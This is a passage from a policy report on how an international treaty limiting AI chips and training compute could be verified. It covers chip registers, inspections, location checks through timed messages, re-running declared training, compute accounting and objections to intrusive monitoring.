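Compliance with a national cap depends directly on the total, so the gap between counts would matter more. Suppose a treaty had capped China at 2.3 million H100-equivalents in June 2026. China would have complied according to the industry ministry's figure of 2.21 million, but broken the treaty according to the data official's figure of 2.43 million. The text of a national cap therefore has to name the chips that count, the date and the body whose count is final. It also needs a margin for error, which should be smaller than the amount of compute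 that would worry the other parties.

### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

The best argument for limiting compute is that it can be measured before anyone builds a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Chips are physical objects, and leading models need thousands of them. The chip supply chain is also narrow. ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous AI." The United States and the Soviet Union used the same approach in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

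The best argument against a compute limit is that countries could obey it and still get the AI it was supposed to prevent. Finke assumes that even a cap on training compute below what developers commonly use won't pause AI development, because data and methods will keep improving. Methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A very different approach to AI might need far fewer chips. A training limit also doesn't restrict how many copies of an existing model a country runs.

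Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors could prove that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger.

If the compute used for leading models doubles every six months, it grows fourfold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, what training can accomplish grows 12-fold a year, or about 1,700-fold over three years. A cap that stopped the growth in compute but left research alone would reduce the three-year figure to 27-fold, and it might be lower because researchers also need compute to test new methods. By this rough calculation, a cap could slow AI development a great deal for a few years, but over decades it would fail without either a falling limit or the restrictions on research that make the MIRI draft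 so controversial.

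## Verifying what a state declares

A treaty that limits AI chips or training runs needs each party to list its chips, and the other parties need a way to check the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks whether a state's declaration is "correct", meaning everything in it is true, and "complete", meaning it leaves nothing out. If a state lists 40,000 H100s at one data center and inspectors find 40,000 there, the entry is correct. But that count can't show whether the state has 5,000 more in a building that isn't on the list.

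### Lessons from nuclear inspections

North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, is the classic case of an incomplete list. The government declared about 90 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990. The plutonium and waste that inspectors sampled at the plant didn't match, and the samples pointed to several operations over a longer period, so the country probably had more plutonium than it had listed. The samples couldn't show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites it suspected of holding waste. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

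The inspectors found the gap by testing what the government had shown them. Similar tests would be harder with AI chips. Plutonium carries chemical traces of its history, but a chip keeps no comparable record of its past work unless someone set it up to keep one. Verifiers for an AI treaty would therefore have to collect evidence from the treaty's first day.

Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that was in force from 2011 to February 2026, each side sent the other a full list of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year and reported changes in between. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identification number. Each side could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year to compare the list with what was at a base. But the checks needed continuing consent. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.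 For nearly three years, until Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, the two governments exchanged lists that neither could check on the ground.

New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers. China alone has well over 2 million AI chips, and a person can carry one.

For AI, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared computing jobs took place, that they followed the rules, that nobody ran other large jobs on the declared chips, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. Verifying a limit on training requires all four tasks, while verifying a cap on chips requires only counting the chips and searching for hidden clusters. A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false job records but only 20% of hidden clusters,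 the real detection rate would be close to 20%.

### From a first list to a tracked stock

The procedure for AI chips would have five steps:

| Step | What it establishes | Access needed | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration with serial numbers | Which chips the state admits to having | Operators' inventories | Operators have inventories, but there is no international register |
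| Physical counts and cameras | The listed chips are there and stay there | Inspectors inside data centers | The equipment does, but no treaty uses it for AI |
| Tracking from the factory | New chips enter the register | Chip plants and shipping records | Not internationally |
| Proof of location | A chip is roughly where the register puts it | A network connection and a secure key in the chip | As an option for newer Nvidia chips |
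| Checks on use | The chips did the declared work and nothing else | Sensors and staff, or code and data | Mostly not |

The register would give each chip's model, serial number, owner and location, and owners would update it after every sale or move. Starting it is the hardest part, because millions of chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. Chip makers such as Nvidia could help by supplying the serial numbers of everything they had shipped. Any number that no country had registered would then be worth investigating. Many of these numbers would belong to chips that had failed, so the register would also need records of destruction.

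Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, the sample must be 299. The size of the site hardly matters. Sampling is much less useful, though, when the limit on missing chips is very low. For a 95% chance of detecting that 16 chips are missing from a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000.

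An inspector's count is also accurate only for the day of the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips and monitor the gates where equipment enters and leaves. The START treaty of 1991 allowed similar monitoring at missile factories. Baker and colleagues would add another IAEA practice, comparing a building with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms.

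None of this requires new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a register and physical counts could be ready in less than a year, and gate monitoring in less than two. They also suggest moving chips into a small number of data centers. Owners would keep their chips, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to watch. The obstacle is political, since governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable facilities.

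New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. To track them, each plant would report its output, and every company that packaged, shipped or installed the chips would record the handover. Such records would also improve national figures. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production run from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, and inspectors at the factories could replace that range with a count. China would surely want something in return for admitting inspectors to plants that the United States is trying to hold back with export controls.

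Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into the register, verifiers have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. They expect that search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as compute limits get lower. Of the eight proposals they compared, seven include a register of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

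### Proving where a chip is

Visiting thousands of sites is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. In the method they favor, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a chip in southern Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometers of the server. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometers away, but it doesn't identify the building.

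A late reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. A chip without a connection can't reply at all. The method also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who copied it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably can't protect their keys against the most capable governments.

For export controls, where the opponents are mostly smugglers, the method may be good enough. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, compares it with video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software, and recommends timed messages backed by physical inspections. The researchers expect a "feasible but non-trivial cost." They think the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they warn that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

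Nvidia already has a version of this, software it announced in December 2025 for monitoring all the GPUs in a data center. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The service, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and can also perform "attestation," a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. According to Nvidia, attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation. That excludes the roughly 4 million Hoppers Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, along with the H20s it sold to China.

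The larger limitation is that customers choose whether to install the software, and an operator with smuggled chips has no reason to. Fleet Intelligence can help an honest company support its declaration, but the absence of the software doesn't show whether a declaration is accurate.

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of location check for exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, timed messages, and other methods the commerce secretary may approve. These methods differ greatly in strength. A certification, for example, is itself a declaration, so its value depends on whether anyone checks it.

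The bill has moved closer to becoming law in 2026. A House committee approved it on March 26, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not yet settled the final text.

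The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes that delay and the bill's call for "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or unannounced. Rehman has no legal background, but the second criticism is sound, because an inspection the operator can predict provides much weaker evidence. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules.

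The industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the company's own software suggests that a rough location check is possible.

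Even a strict version of this law would be only a partial model for a treaty. It covers chips exported from the United States, so it leaves out the 72% of recent AI compute that Epoch AI estimates is inside the country, and it can't cover Huawei's chips. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the servers. China is unlikely to accept that arrangement for its own declaration, so a treaty would need an operator that both sides trusted.

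### Checking what the chips did

To enforce a limit on training, verifiers also need evidence of what the chips ran. The main options differ in how much they reveal and in how much work remains:

| Method | What verifiers learn | Main access needed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which programs and data each chip used | Chips that both sides trust | Protection that withstands a government |
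| Network taps | What data passed between chips | Devices on the network links | The devices, and software to interpret the data |
| Power sensors | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Meters on chips, servers or racks | Reliable conversion from power to operations |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job gives the declared result | Code, data and saved results | Computing clusters that both sides trust |
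| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible violations of any kind | Private contact with staff | Evidence of how well they would work against a state |

Security features in the chip could provide the clearest evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved basic software. That software could then keep a signed record of each job, for example to certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. Confidential computing lets two parties combine encrypted data for one agreed purpose. A verifier could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the developer the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

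All the parties to that pilot wanted it to work, but a treaty would have to rely on the same features in chips that a suspicious government owns and may have helped to design. The security record of these features is not yet good enough for that. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions. Designers can't repair most faults in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

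Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because the two sides can inspect the devices together and keep them simple. A network tap copies a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and software compares the sample with what the declared job should produce. The most thorough taps would require new network hardware, since some links are in the same package as the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a related design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, which puts a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof box. They estimated that the design would take one to two years to develop, and that producing the boxes and fitting them to existing chips would take about another year.

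Re-running, like a financial audit, checks a sample of the work. While training a model, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the code and the order of the data. The verifier later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks whether the results agree. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for serial numbers. If a run has 1,000 intervals and 5% are false, checking 59 intervals gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one and repeats about 6% of the original computing.

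The results may not match exactly even if the operator is honest. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and GPUs often change the order to save time. Verifiers would therefore have to allow small differences or require methods that always give the same answer. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on infrastructure that gave fully repeatable results, which suggests such a requirement is practical.

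Re-running also requires a place where the verifier can handle another country's code without being able to take it away. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" for this, though none exists. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected state would guard the room around them and limit what leaves it, perhaps to a single yes or no.

A simpler method restricts the connections between chips. Training across many chips normally requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while generating text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart propose groups of about 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code. But 128 H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months, so the groups would have to be smaller or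 inspectors would need other checks. If the limit were 10^25, the same group would need more than six years to reach it. Slow links also make some permitted work, such as generating video, harder.

The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. Large AI projects involve many employees who might notice a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. Interviewers would ask only about agreed subjects. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report chip smuggling and protect them from retaliation (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*).

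It is unclear how well this would work in a country that closely watches its employees or gives secret work only to a small, loyal group. It may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know about each project.

Money has gone mostly into building chips, and very little into verifying how they are used. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for the sealed-box approach in 2024, with another $2–10 million expected for security hardware in 2025. In early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of the technical problems they listed. They recommend that researchers build prototypes and have experts try to break them before mass production begins.

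### Compute accounting

Re-running a declared job can confirm that it took place, but not that it was the only one. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the declared jobs with all the work the chips could have done. If the declared jobs account for almost all of that capacity, there isn't enough left over for a forbidden training run.

A data center with 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of their peak FP16 speed performs 10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 10^25 operations. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations is about 10% of that, so the operator has to explain more than 90% of the work to rule it out. Over a year the same chips perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The forbidden run is then only 0.8% of the total, and the operator has to explain more than 99.2%.

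| Chips and period | Total operations | Share that equals 10^24 | Share that equals 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10% | More than the total |
| 10,000 H100s, one year | 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.8% | More than the total |
| 100,000 H100s, one year | 1.2 × 10^27 | 0.08% | 80% |
| 1 million H100s, one year | 1.2 × 10^28 | 0.008% | 8% |

Whether accounting can work therefore depends heavily on the limit. A verifier checking a million chips could tolerate an error of several percent if the limit were 10^27 operations, but the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would require an error of less than one part in 10,000. China's official stock of about 2.6 million H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 operations in about 16 minutes.

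These margins are somewhat too strict, because unexplained work is a danger only if the operator could have combined it into one training run. A few idle minutes on thousands of separate machines may be useless for such a run. But the verifier needs evidence that the machines were separate, such as evidence from the restrictions on connections.

In practice, the verifier doesn't know that the chips ran at 40% of peak. An AI chip's rate can be anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of peak, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe gets around this by counting hours:

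> chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable share of peak)

The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator declares jobs totaling 9.2 × 10^24 operations, and the best achievable rate is 40% of peak, those jobs account for about 6.5 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.7 million are just enough for an undeclared run of 10^24 operations.

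The verifier has to choose the best achievable rate carefully. If it is too low, an operator with unusually efficient software could do extra work without leaving any unexplained hours. If it is too high, honest operators will seem to be hiding work. Suppose an operator declares everything and its chips ran at 40%, but the verifier assumes they could have reached 45%. The declared jobs then account for only 89% of the hours, and the remaining 11% would be enough for the verifier to suspect a forbidden run, although there was none. For the yearly margin of 0.8%, the verifier would have to know the achievable rate to within about a third of a percentage point. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, its speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is more than that margin.

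Power sensors can narrow the uncertainty. A chip that is switched off uses no power, so a meter can confirm that it was idle, which would matter at China's underused local centers. A verifier can also multiply power by the chip's estimated operations per unit of energy, but that estimate changes with the job, the temperature and the chip's age. Or the verifier can compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. Combining these methods helps, but nobody has shown that they can reach 0.8% against an operator who wants to deceive the verifier.

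A verifier who finds a gap in the accounts should investigate before accusing the state. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation first, then checking more of the site's chips and jobs, and then allowing methods that are normally too intrusive. In an extreme case, the verifier could ask the state to switch off the data center during the investigation.

### Objections to intrusive monitoring

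Governments may object that inspections would reveal where their data centers are and expose training code and model weights to theft. On location, Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is strong, and satellites can find the largest data centers anyway. The concern about theft is harder to answer, and Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would risk leaking sensitive information. Trusted clusters could reduce the risk, but until someone has built and tested one, a government has reason to accept counts, cameras and power meters while refusing access to its code.

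Monitoring can also look like foreign control. China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia over concerns about its verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware. The concern is fair when one country's company checks chips inside another country and reports to its own government. A treaty could treat both sides equally by using identical devices that each side has taken apart and examined, and by sending inspectors to both American and Chinese data centers. That would address the one-sidedness, but it would not satisfy a government that wants no foreign inspectors at all. Such a government could still agree to a limit that others can check from outside, though only a very high limit can be checked that way.

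The cost depends mostly on how much precision the treaty requires. Monitoring a million chips individually takes a million sensors, while putting one meter on each rack of 72 chips takes only about 14,000, with larger errors. Keeping records for later checks is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a large model's inputs and outputs for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing them. The larger costs would come from replacing insecure chips, slowing permitted work and investigating false alarms. A treaty with a high limit could avoid much of this expense. Supporters of a low limit have to argue that the danger justifies it, as Scher and colleagues do.

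The objection about abuse is most serious for systems that can stop a chip as well as observe it. Under some proposals, chips would shut down unless they regularly received a license. Whoever issued the licenses could disable another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Nvidia says its software isn't a "kill switch" and that any location checks are optional, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the verifier see the licenses without being able to refuse them. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews, because governments could use them against their own citizens. Monitoring could still reveal what ordinary people do with AI, so Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to clusters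 with thousands of chips. This objection is stronger against the MIRI draft, whose limit of 16 H100s would affect far smaller owners.
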